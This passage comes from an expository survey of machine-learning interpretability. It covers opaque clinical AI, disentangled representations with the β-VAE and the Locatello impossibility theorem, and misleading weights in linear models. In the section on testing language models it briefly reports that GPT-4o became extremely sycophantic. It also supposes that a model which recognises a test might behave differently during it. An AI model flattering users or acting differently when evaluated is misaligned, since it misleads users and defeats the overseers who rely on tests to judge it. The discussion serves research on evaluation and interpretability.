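The choice also leaves out an interpretable machine that cures 90%, which Rudin would want someone to look for first. It also concerns surgery, where patients mostly want a cure. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions about whether further treatment is pointless. Disputes over these decisions often arise because families don't know what doctors expect to happen, or whether the doctors are withdrawing treatment because it won't work or because resources are scarce. An opaque system might make a more accurate prognosis and still make these disputes worse.

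Some people also conclude from the example that human surgeons are black boxes too, and we trust them anyway. Lipton replies that people can often explain their actions by referring to how the world works. For example, every speaker at the 2017 symposium could say why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations may be incomplete or dishonest, but he doubts that anyone who dismisses them lives without asking other people for reasons. His reply shows that surgeons can offer explanations the machine can't, but it doesn't settle whether those explanations are worth ten percentage points.

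### What opacity puts at risk

Grote considers opacity a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. He thinks it threatens two main purposes in clinical medicine: making sure that a model works outside its training conditions, and helping doctors and models make good decisions together.

The first risk is clearest in models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Grote cites a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found that many of these models achieved high accuracy by using text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. A test at a second hospital might expose such a model if the markers there were different. But the developers would not learn from the test what to fix, and if both hospitals used the same markers, the model could pass.

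Grote uses this kind of failure to argue against London's comparison with drugs. People often assume that a drug trial's results will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, although philosophers dispute how far. But a model may fail even at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or patients differ. Grote gives the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the system could not grade.

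The Thai case shows that a trial in one place may not be enough, but it isn't good evidence that interpretability is needed, since a perfectly interpretable model would have received the same dark images. Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise. Developers could instead collect more varied data or remove misleading details from the images. He doubts that either would be enough alone, because privacy rules limit the supply of medical data and there are too many possible confounders to remove. The repeated audits that London requires would help, but developers would have to test the model again whenever conditions change.

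The second risk is that a doctor who doesn't know what a model relied on will find it hard to know when to overrule it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would permit a black box where the physician can independently confirm its suggestion, much as a writer can confirm an error found by a spelling checker. This seems workable for a model that points out a possible tumour on a scan. It is less helpful for a model Grote describes, which predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, because a doctor who waits for confirmation loses the benefit of the warning.

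Besides counting the kidney model's errors, its developers had it predict known biomarkers of kidney injury and set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the output changed. These checks fall somewhere between testing a model and interpreting it. Grote considers them useful but thinks they can't guarantee stable performance with so many inputs, especially since doctors often don't know which relationships in the body are causal.

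Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy doesn't automatically benefit patients, because doctors may misread or reject the output. Experts sometimes ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake, even when following it would give better results, and they are more likely to do this when they find it opaque. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley and colleagues apply the phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy. Their argument is a good objection to choosing models by test scores. It is weaker against London's full proposal, because a trial that measures patients' health would also include the harm done when doctors ignore good advice.

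Grote favours networks with some readable parts, but the evidence he gives for them is thin. His main example, a mammogram classifier from Rudin's group, had an AUC about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. He notes that nobody had established how it compared with an unconstrained network or whether it reduced doctors' errors. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, is more moderate. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

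### Testing language models

The same disagreement has since moved to large language models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but concedes that gains in safety have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations.

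Potts disagrees that large networks are too complex to understand, replying that biologists study systems nobody designed and are not discouraged. He also rejects the objection that interpretability is only analysis, arguing that it has led to better models. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image networks to find a classifier that set a record. Potts also says that careful study of how language models represent word order helped make much longer inputs possible.

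Some of these successes depend on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability when it improves a model, but he doesn't count the informal analysis of GPT-4o as a success for the field. Krishnan's complaint about the word applies here. If interpretability includes any careful study of what a network does, almost nobody would call it unnecessary. Its record is less impressive if the word means explaining a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

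Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems to search for bad behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as situations become more consequential and adversarial. GPT-4o provides no support for this forecast, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. A clinical trial assumes that the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, whereas a model that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

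## The case for disentangled representations, and the limit on learning them

If Rudin's bird classifier encoded beak colour in one number and beak shape in another, a user could see which one made a pair of heads count as similar. Supporters of disentangled representations also expect networks that use them to need fewer labelled examples, adapt more easily to new tasks and make it easier to treat people fairly.

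### What separate factors should make easier

The simplest argument for disentangled representations is that they could reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017) describes a simulator that chooses an object's shape, colour and size independently, so it can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes give 1,000 combinations. If one part of the representation depends only on shape, a classifier that uses that part could in principle learn the shapes from ten labelled pictures, one of each, and then work on the other 990 combinations. With an entangled representation, it might need labelled pictures of every shape in many colours and sizes.

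Bengio and colleagues argue that disentangled representations should help with new tasks. They expect different tasks to depend on overlapping subsets of the same factors, and what a network learns about one factor to usually hold for many settings of the others. They note that representation-learning methods won two competitions in 2011 on transferring knowledge between tasks. These wins don't show that separating the factors helped, since an entangled representation can also keep everything a later task needs.

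Locatello and colleagues list fair machine learning among the uses for which researchers have found disentanglement helpful. For example, if a lender's representation of applicants stored sex in one dimension and nowhere else, the lender could delete that dimension before training a model on the rest. But deleting it would not be enough to make the model fair if other factors correlated with sex, just as a lender's model with no input for sex can still disadvantage women.

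### What counts as a separate factor

These arguments assume we know what the factors are. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) try to define them by the changes an object can undergo while remaining the same object. Their example is a grid with one object, which can move up, down, left or right and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. When the object leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge.

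Mathematicians call such a set of changes a symmetry group, because any two combine into another and each can be undone. This group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it divides into three parts and each subgroup changes only its own part. A part may have several dimensions, so the representation could store colour as amounts of red, green and blue.

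The definition explains why some factors can't be separated. If you turn a book 90° around one axis and then 90° around another, it ends up in a different orientation than if you reverse the order. The group of rotations therefore doesn't split into one subgroup per axis, so a disentangled code needs a single part for the book's whole orientation.

But the definition doesn't determine which split to use. Suppose the grid has as many columns as the colour wheel has steps. We could then describe every change in horizontal position and colour as a combination of two moves, "step right" and "step right while changing colour". A code that fits this description has one dimension for colour and another for position minus colour. It satisfies the definition, though few people would want it. In the 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues call such splits unnatural and leave the problem of finding the natural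 one to future work.

### How the β-VAE works

Most attempts to learn a disentangled code without labels use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over possible codes, usually by giving a mean and a variance for each dimension. A decoder takes a code z drawn from this distribution and tries to reconstruct the image. The β-VAE of Higgins, Matthey and colleagues trains both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

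E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

Here p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image given the code z, and E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). This part is large when the code contains enough detail to reconstruct the image.

The other part is a penalty. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually an independent standard normal for every dimension, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one dimension with mean μ and variance σ², it equals

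½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If the encoder always gives a dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the penalty is zero, but the dimension is pure noise and carries no information about the image. A mean of 2 with a variance of 0.01 locates the image precisely along that dimension, and the penalty is about 3.8. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from passing on information about the image, and β sets how strongly. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

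Higgins and colleagues derive the formula by seeking the best reconstruction subject to an upper limit on the divergence. They hypothesise that when the limit is tight, the most efficient way to describe an image is by the independent factors that produced it. With β = 5 on pictures of chairs, individual dimensions controlled the chair's rotation, its width and the style of its legs, although nobody had labelled the widths or the legs. With β = 250 on photographs of celebrities, they found dimensions for the angle of the head, the emotion and the hairstyle. A high β makes reconstructions lose fine detail. Researchers also can't calculate the best β in advance, so they must choose it using some labels or by inspecting the pictures.

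Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, try to explain why the penalty helps. They show that its average over the dataset is a sum of three quantities:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z)‖∏q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ)‖p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is how much information the code carries about the image. The middle quantity, called total correlation, is zero exactly when the dimensions of the code are independent across the dataset. The last sum keeps each dimension close to its prior. A high β penalises all three, including the information the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues therefore increase the penalty on total correlation alone, and report more disentanglement for the same loss of quality in modelling the images.

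In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) doubt that β directly encourages disentanglement. They prove that raising β mainly makes the encoder noisier, so the codes of different images overlap more. With the usual prior, rotating all the codes and adjusting the decoder to match also leaves the value of the objective exactly the same. On a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, they saw no gain in disentanglement from raising β.

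They do mention one indirect effect. Most encoders give each dimension its own variance and allow no correlations between dimensions. This restriction tends to favour codes with less dependence between dimensions, and the result about rotations doesn't cover it. Some of the β-VAE's success may therefore be due to a choice that engineers made mostly for convenience.

### Two ways of scoring a code

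Independence alone is not enough for disentanglement, as Higgins, Matthey and colleagues point out, because older statistical methods easily produce independent dimensions that match none of the factors. Researchers therefore compare codes with the true factors. Chen and colleagues propose the mutual information gap, or MIG. For K known factors v₁, …, v_K it is

(1/K) Σₖ [I(best dimension; vₖ) − I(second-best dimension; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

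where H(vₖ) is our uncertainty about a factor before seeing the code, and I(·; vₖ) is how much a dimension reduces it. Four equally common colours, for example, have an uncertainty of 2 bits. If the best dimension supplies 1.8 bits about colour and the next best supplies 0.3, colour scores (1.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75.

Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Like the scores Dervishaj and colleagues used for recommender systems, it depends on which dimensions a model uses to predict each factor. According to *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, disentanglement is high if each dimension captures at most one factor, completeness is high if each factor is captured by a single dimension, and informativeness is how much the code reveals about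 the factors.

The scores reward different things, as we can see by imagining four codes that all contain full information about an object's colour and shape.

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for colour, one for shape | High | High | High |
| Two copies of colour, one dimension for shape | Low for colour | High | Low for colour, if the predictor uses both copies |
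| Colour and shape packed into one dimension, the other blank | High | Low | High |
| Two dimensions that each mix colour and shape | Low | Low | Low |

A code that packs every factor into one dimension can get a perfect MIG score, which is surely not what people want from disentanglement. This may rarely matter in practice, since *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) found in a large comparison that MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked real models similarly. A bigger limitation is that computing either score requires the true values of the factors, which researchers rarely know outside artificial datasets.

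### The impossibility theorem

The same paper proves that no method can learn a disentangled code for arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. Take any two or more factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent and have a probability density. Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere

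∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

With normally distributed factors, an ordinary rotation is enough. Let z₁ be an object's brightness and z₂ its size, both measured on scales that make them independent standard normals. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u₁ and u₂ are linear combinations of normal variables, so each is normal, with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0. Since they are also jointly normal, they are independent standard normals, just like z₁ and z₂.

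If g is the process that draws an image from brightness and size, we can build another that draws the same image from u:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2)

This works because the two expressions inside g equal z₁ and z₂. The two processes produce the same images with the same probabilities. But an object with brightness 1 and size 1 has u = (1.41, 0), and if we increase only its size to 2, u becomes (2.12, −0.71). Both dimensions change, so u is entangled with respect to brightness and size. A code that is disentangled for one description is entangled for the other, and we can't determine which description is right by collecting more images.

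Rotation alone doesn't preserve every distribution. If both factors are uniform, for instance, their values fill a square, and rotating it by 45° produces a diamond. But we can transform each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate, and then convert the results back into uniform variables. The new variables fill the original square evenly and still mix both factors.

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures, had known of a similar problem since 1999. They call the sources identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes. According to *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026), the sources are identifiable up to order and scale if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one source is normally distributed. Identifiability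 is difficult to achieve in deep learning because a flexible decoder can undo almost any scrambling.

The theorem doesn't show that training will always produce an entangled code. The process g may be simpler than g′, and networks may tend to learn the simpler one. But success would then depend on the assumption that the true factors give the simplest description, which the data can't confirm. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

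### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how existing methods do in practice. They used six methods, including the β-VAE and the method of Chen and colleagues, with six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in training). They then scored the models on six metrics.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Adding the strength of the penalty raised this to 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method. This is true of seed and penalty strength combined, but the seed alone mattered only slightly more than the method, and penalty strength added less than either. The seed is still the most awkward of the three, because nobody can know beforehand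 which seeds will turn out well.

Unreliable training might not matter if engineers could recognise a good model afterwards, but this is hard to do without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between disentanglement and quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best in another case. When only the seed changed, the reused settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric changed too. An engineer who has labels can select a better model, but could also use those labels in training.

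Most of the methods penalise dependence between the dimensions of codes sampled from the encoder, and in the experiments stronger penalties generally reduced it. In practice, people use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the dimensions of the mean became more dependent as the penalty grew.

All six methods were VAE variants with the same architecture and ten dimensions, and the images were mostly simple or artificial, so the study can't rule out that a very different method would be reliable. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven metrics. It reaches the same main conclusions and adds that the metrics don't always agree about which codes are disentangled.

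### Pairs of examples

A model can't distinguish brightness and size from their mixtures using unlabelled images alone, so most researchers now look for extra information. One source is pairs of images that share some of their factors. If two images show an object at the same brightness but different sizes, only one number changes in the code z, while both change in the rotated code u. A training rule that penalizes codes for each number that changes would therefore favour z. This counts as weak supervision because nobody has to identify or measure the factors.

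Some of the pairs have to keep brightness fixed and others have to keep size fixed. If brightness and size always change together, the pairs can't separate them.

Video seems a natural source of pairs because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, only a few factors tend to change from one moment to the next. But even a passing car changes its position, apparent size and lighting all at once. A robot can get better pairs by moving one object at a time, which is roughly what Higgins, Amos and colleagues mean when they suggest that agents could find the natural factors by acting in the world. A hospital's archive of single scans is much less helpful, because a radiologist can't scan the same tumour in an older patient to get a pair that differs only in age.

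### Labels that shift the factors

Another approach uses an auxiliary variable recorded with each example, such as the time, place or experimental condition. The best-known version, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), assumes that the factors are independent once we know the auxiliary variable, and that their distributions change with it in sufficiently varied ways.

The brightness and size example shows why this can help. Suppose both factors have variance 1 at one site, but the variance of brightness is 4 at a second site. At the second site, u₁ and u₂ each have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. This rules out the rotation, because brightness and size are independent at both sites while the mixtures are correlated at the second. If both variances had risen to 4, the mixtures would have stayed independent, and knowing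 the site would not have helped distinguish them from the true factors. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture takes more variation, and the number of sites the iVAE proof requires grows with the number of factors.

Many datasets record a time or place, so an auxiliary variable is often available, though Cunningham notes that this isn't true in every setting. We can't observe the factors, so it is harder to know whether the variable shifts them in the required way. At real hospitals, for example, age and disease severity are probably correlated even within a single site, which would violate the independence assumption.

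Experiments are a better source of labels because the researcher decides who or what receives the treatment. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, present DisCoVR, a method for data from such experiments. It learns one code for what all conditions share and another for what is specific to each. To keep information about the condition out of the shared code, they train a classifier to guess the condition from an image or measurement reconstructed from that code alone, and penalise the encoder when the classifier succeeds.

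Slavutsky and colleagues tested their method on gene activity in 13,999 immune cells from eight lupus patients. Of these cells, 6,548 had been exposed to interferon beta, a signalling protein. The shared code grouped the cells by type, and the condition-specific code captured the effect of the interferon. By comparing reconstructions with and without that code, they could also see which genes the interferon had affected.

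This result is useful to biologists, but the disentanglement is more modest than Bengio and colleagues hoped for. DisCoVR separates two groups of factors, but not the factors within each group. It also assumes that the shared factors have the same distribution in every condition. If the treated sample had contained many more cells of one type, cell type would have helped to predict the treatment, and the penalty would have pushed it out of the shared code. Researchers can try to prevent such imbalances in a controlled experiment, but in hospital records, patients who receive different treatments usually differ in other ways too.

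### Assumptions about structure

Researchers can also build the extra information into the model. Mathieu and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects the structure we expect, such as clusters, a hierarchy, or sparsity (only a few factors being active in any one example). They found that simple changes to the prior could improve disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders for language models rely on sparsity.

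A prior with independent but non-normal dimensions rules out most rotations. But the impossibility theorem shows that it still allows other functions that mix the factors, so the form of the decoder has to exclude those. Choosing the prior also requires knowledge that people may not have. Mathieu and colleagues admit that the choice is subjective and depends on the intended use, but they argue that the usual assumption of independence is subjective too. They think independence is often a bad assumption, because real data may have far more factors than the code has dimensions, and the factors may depend on each other.

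Cunningham objects to these approaches partly because they look for one set of factors that describes the whole dataset. His alternative, Riemannian ICA, seeks only directions of change that are independent near a given example. It measures distances between examples by how much a pretrained network's representation changes, then looks for directions in which the probability density separates into independent parts, to a second-order approximation. This places weaker requirements on the network, which need not be invertible everywhere.

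The method recovered the true sources in artificial tests where Cunningham knew the density and the distances exactly. For real images, we would first have to estimate the density, which is hard. The method also can't resolve every ambiguity. If we applied it directly to brightness and size with ordinary distances, every pair of perpendicular directions would qualify equally well, because the joint density of two independent standard normals doesn't change under rotation.

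## Whether linear models are interpretable

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. It has no learned representation to disentangle, and anyone who knows what the inputs mean can apparently see what the model does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used such a model to predict apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. Their model adds $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's other features. In a neural network, the effect of an extra bathroom could depend on every other input.

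Many people call linear models interpretable because the formula is short, each input's contribution is easy to calculate, and mathematicians understand the training. These reasons are mostly sound. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, dispute the second one. They argue that the weights are averages over everyone in the training data, so a linear model can't show a rejected mortgage applicant what weakened the application. But for each input, we can subtract a typical applicant's value from this applicant's value and multiply the difference by the weight. The result is the exact amount by which that input raised or lowered the score relative to a typical applicant's.

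In logistic regression, these amounts add up to log odds, which are less intuitive than dollars. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

### Lipton's three tests

Lipton accepts that linear models do better than deep networks on algorithmic transparency. In ordinary linear regression, a graph of the average squared error against the weights is shaped like a bowl, so a training method that keeps going downhill will reach the smallest error. But he denies that linear models always do better on simulatability or decomposability.

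Simulatability depends on the number of inputs. In an earlier essay for the website KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a linear model that diagnoses diabetes from a million inputs, as might happen in genomics. Someone doing one multiplication per second would need more than eleven days to work out a single prediction. Looking only at the inputs with the largest contributions would leave out most of what determined the output if the evidence were spread over all the inputs. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with enough inputs.

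Decomposability depends on whether the inputs are understandable. Engineers often transform them heavily before fitting a linear model, for example by rescaling word counts by each word's rarity or compressing many measurements into a few. The weights then depend on this processing. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, so Lipton sees a trade-off between keeping the model simple and keeping its inputs simple. He cites his own work on clinical time series, where linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks only if they were no longer decomposable.

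This comparison is slightly unfair to linear models. Decomposability concerns parameters as well as inputs, and people can rarely say what a single weight inside a network means, so a network with readable inputs meets only part of the criterion. But he is right that calling a model "linear" guarantees very little. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model is linear only relative to a chosen set of inputs. A formula with both age and age squared is linear if we count age squared as an input. The last layer of an image classifier is typically a linear model whose input is the network's representation, but nobody considers the classifier readable for that reason.

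Lipton also thinks deep networks have an advantage in some post-hoc explanations, because people can visualise their representations or use them to find similar cases. He grants that linear models seem to have a better record in studying nature, but he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

### Why an irrelevant input can get a large weight

The weights can mislead even in a model that passes all three tests. Suppose we want to predict a quantity s from two inputs:

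x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

Here s and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. x₂ alone is useless for predicting s. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear model has weights (1, −1) and makes no errors. Without x₂, the best linear model would be ½x₁, with an average squared error of ½.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a model can predict better by comparing each patient's pressure with what is normal for their age. The model will then have a negative weight on age, and a reader might conclude that aging protects against the disease.

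The useless input can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, only x₁ carries information about which of two classes a case belongs to, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best linear model has

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

With a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation three times as large for x₁ as for x₂, the weight on x₂ is 2.7 times the size of the weight on x₁.

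Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed converting the weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the output. For a model with one output ŷ, we can do this by calculating

Cov(x, ŷ) = Σw

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example with s and n, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. This gives

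Cov(x₁, ŷ) = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

Cov(x₂, ŷ) = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The covariances are therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that x₂ is unrelated to s. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that the suppressor also gets zero in the example with two classes. If a model has several correlated outputs, we also have to multiply the covariances by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix, according to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

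The weights show how to calculate the output, and how it would change if someone changed one recorded value and left the others alone. The covariances show which inputs rise and fall with the output across the people in the data. The 2014 paper illustrates this difference with two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, so a large weight on a place that only helps to cancel noise would be dangerously misleading. Someone building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate mainly needs accurate predictions, which the weights provide. Researchers often plot the weights as a map of the brain. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, say that such maps are hard to interpret because the recordings contain many noisy and highly correlated inputs.

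The covariances have the opposite weakness. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that they depend on the weights only through the predictions. Large areas of a brain image can therefore have high covariances even if the model ignores them. If the example had a third input x₃ = s + m, where m is another independent noise term, the model wouldn't need x₃ and would give it a weight of zero, but its covariance with the output would be 1. Someone checking whether a lender's formula includes a person's postcode should therefore look at the weights.

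It can be unclear what "using" an input means. Suppose x₁ is a measurement that tends to be higher for one sex, for reasons unrelated to repaying loans, and x₂ records sex so that the model can correct for this. An auditor who changed the recorded sex would see the scores change, but one who compared the average scores of men and women would find no difference. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that a high weight on a protected attribute doesn't show that the model bases its predictions on that attribute. This seems too strong, since the model uses the attribute in its calculation. But the weight alone doesn't show that either sex gets lower scores.

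Suppressors are no reason to prefer neural networks. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues report that many popular explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods, also attribute importance to suppressors. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that linear models trained on a network's internal activations have the same problem.

### Inputs that move together

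The data determine the weights exactly in the suppressor example, but not when two inputs are copies of each other. If x₂ = x₁ for everyone in the training data, the three models below make the same predictions, as does any other model whose two weights add up to 2.

| Model | Apparent role of x₂ | Output if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | Output if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | Irrelevant | 2 | 2 |
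| x₁ + x₂ | As important as x₁ | 2 | 3 |
| 5x₁ − 3x₂ | Lowers the output | 2 | −1 |

The solution is not unique here, because many sets of weights give the same minimum loss. More data of the same kind won't help, just as more images can't distinguish brightness and size from their mixtures. The choice of weights starts to matter if the inputs later stop varying together, for instance because a second hospital measures them differently.

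Engineers usually settle the choice by adding a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the first model in the table, 2 for the second and 34 for the third, so it favours the second. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which is 2, 2 and 8, so it rules out the third model but doesn't separate the first two. The penalty makes the weights more stable, but it doesn't identify which input matters in the world. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, warn that without causal knowledge, people may suppress the cause and keep an input that merely depends on it.

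Exact copies are easy to find and remove. Inputs that are merely similar are more common, and can produce weights with surprising signs. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, consider predicting children's ages from their heights and weights, after putting both inputs on a common scale. The inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the best model is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

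Heavier children are older on average, but the model gives body weight a negative coefficient (−0.94) because it already takes height into account, and in these data, the heavier of two children of the same height is probably the younger. The covariances with the output are both positive, about 1.27 for height and 0.97 for body weight. The negative coefficient isn't an error, since leaving out body weight would raise the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.42.

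Salih and Wang object that the usual reading of a coefficient, as the effect of one input while the others stay constant, is unrealistic when the inputs change together. Here it is realistic enough, because some children have the same height but different weights. The reading is much less useful when hardly anyone in the data has the combination of inputs being considered, because the prediction is then an extrapolation along a straight line.

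### Units and causes

A linear model's weights depend on the units of its inputs, so the largest weight need not belong to the most important input, though people often assume it does. Huber and colleagues describe a model that adds 0.3 times a tumour's size in square millimetres to 0.5 times its percentage growth since the last test, along with a measure of its shape. If we measure size in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30. The predictions are the same, but size now appears far more important than growth.

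A common remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation before fitting the model. The weights then don't depend on the choice of units, though Salih and Wang note that users can't easily tell what a change of one millimetre would do. The weights also depend on how much the inputs vary in the dataset. If the tumours in a hospital's dataset are nearly the same size, the weight on size will be small even if an unusually large tumour would greatly increase the predicted risk.

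Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a sum of a size, a shape and a percentage has no physical meaning, so no doctor could accept it as an explanation. But the weights convert the inputs into a common unit before the model adds them. Bathrooms and square feet are also different kinds of things, but it makes sense to add their contributions in dollars. The tumour score is harder to understand because it has no familiar unit.

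Interpreting weights as causal effects is a more serious mistake. Lipton's diabetes model might have an input for blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better than sugar intake does. The model will then shift weight from sugar intake to glucose, and someone looking for ways to prevent diabetes might wrongly conclude that sugar intake doesn't matter. When a model also includes the consequences of an input, a small weight on that input is weak evidence that changing it would do nothing.

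The covariances don't solve this problem. In the suppressor example, x₁ has a covariance of 1 with the output, but x₁ is an effect of s, so changing x₁ would leave s unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues compare this to treating a symptom, which can improve a model's input without curing the disease. To learn what would change the outcome, we need an experiment or other knowledge of what causes what.

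### What people do with the weights

These mathematical problems would matter less if people could still reliably use simple linear models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. The models had two to five inputs with meaningless names, and the network had only three hidden units. For the regression and the network, participants filled in worksheets that took them through each multiplication and addition. They then had to predict the model's yes-or-no answer after a small change to one input, without a new worksheet. Slack and colleagues analysed responses from the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

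| Model | Correct for the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Random guessing would get half of the answers right on each task. Participants did better than that with logistic regression, but more than a third of them still answered incorrectly for the original input, despite the worksheet. On that task, they were not significantly more accurate with logistic regression than with the network. After the change, they were significantly more accurate with logistic regression, because their accuracy with the network was barely above chance.

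Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are locally interpretable and that networks are not. Calling logistic regression interpretable is generous, since fewer than half of participants answered both questions about it correctly. They suggest that some participants may not have understood the numerical tasks, so people who often work with formulas might do much better. The experiment also doesn't test whether people understand what a model implies about its subject, because the inputs didn't represent anything.

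In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,250 people recruited online predicted prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. Four groups had a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and square feet) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After rounding, both models made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the four groups with a model, so any difference between those four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

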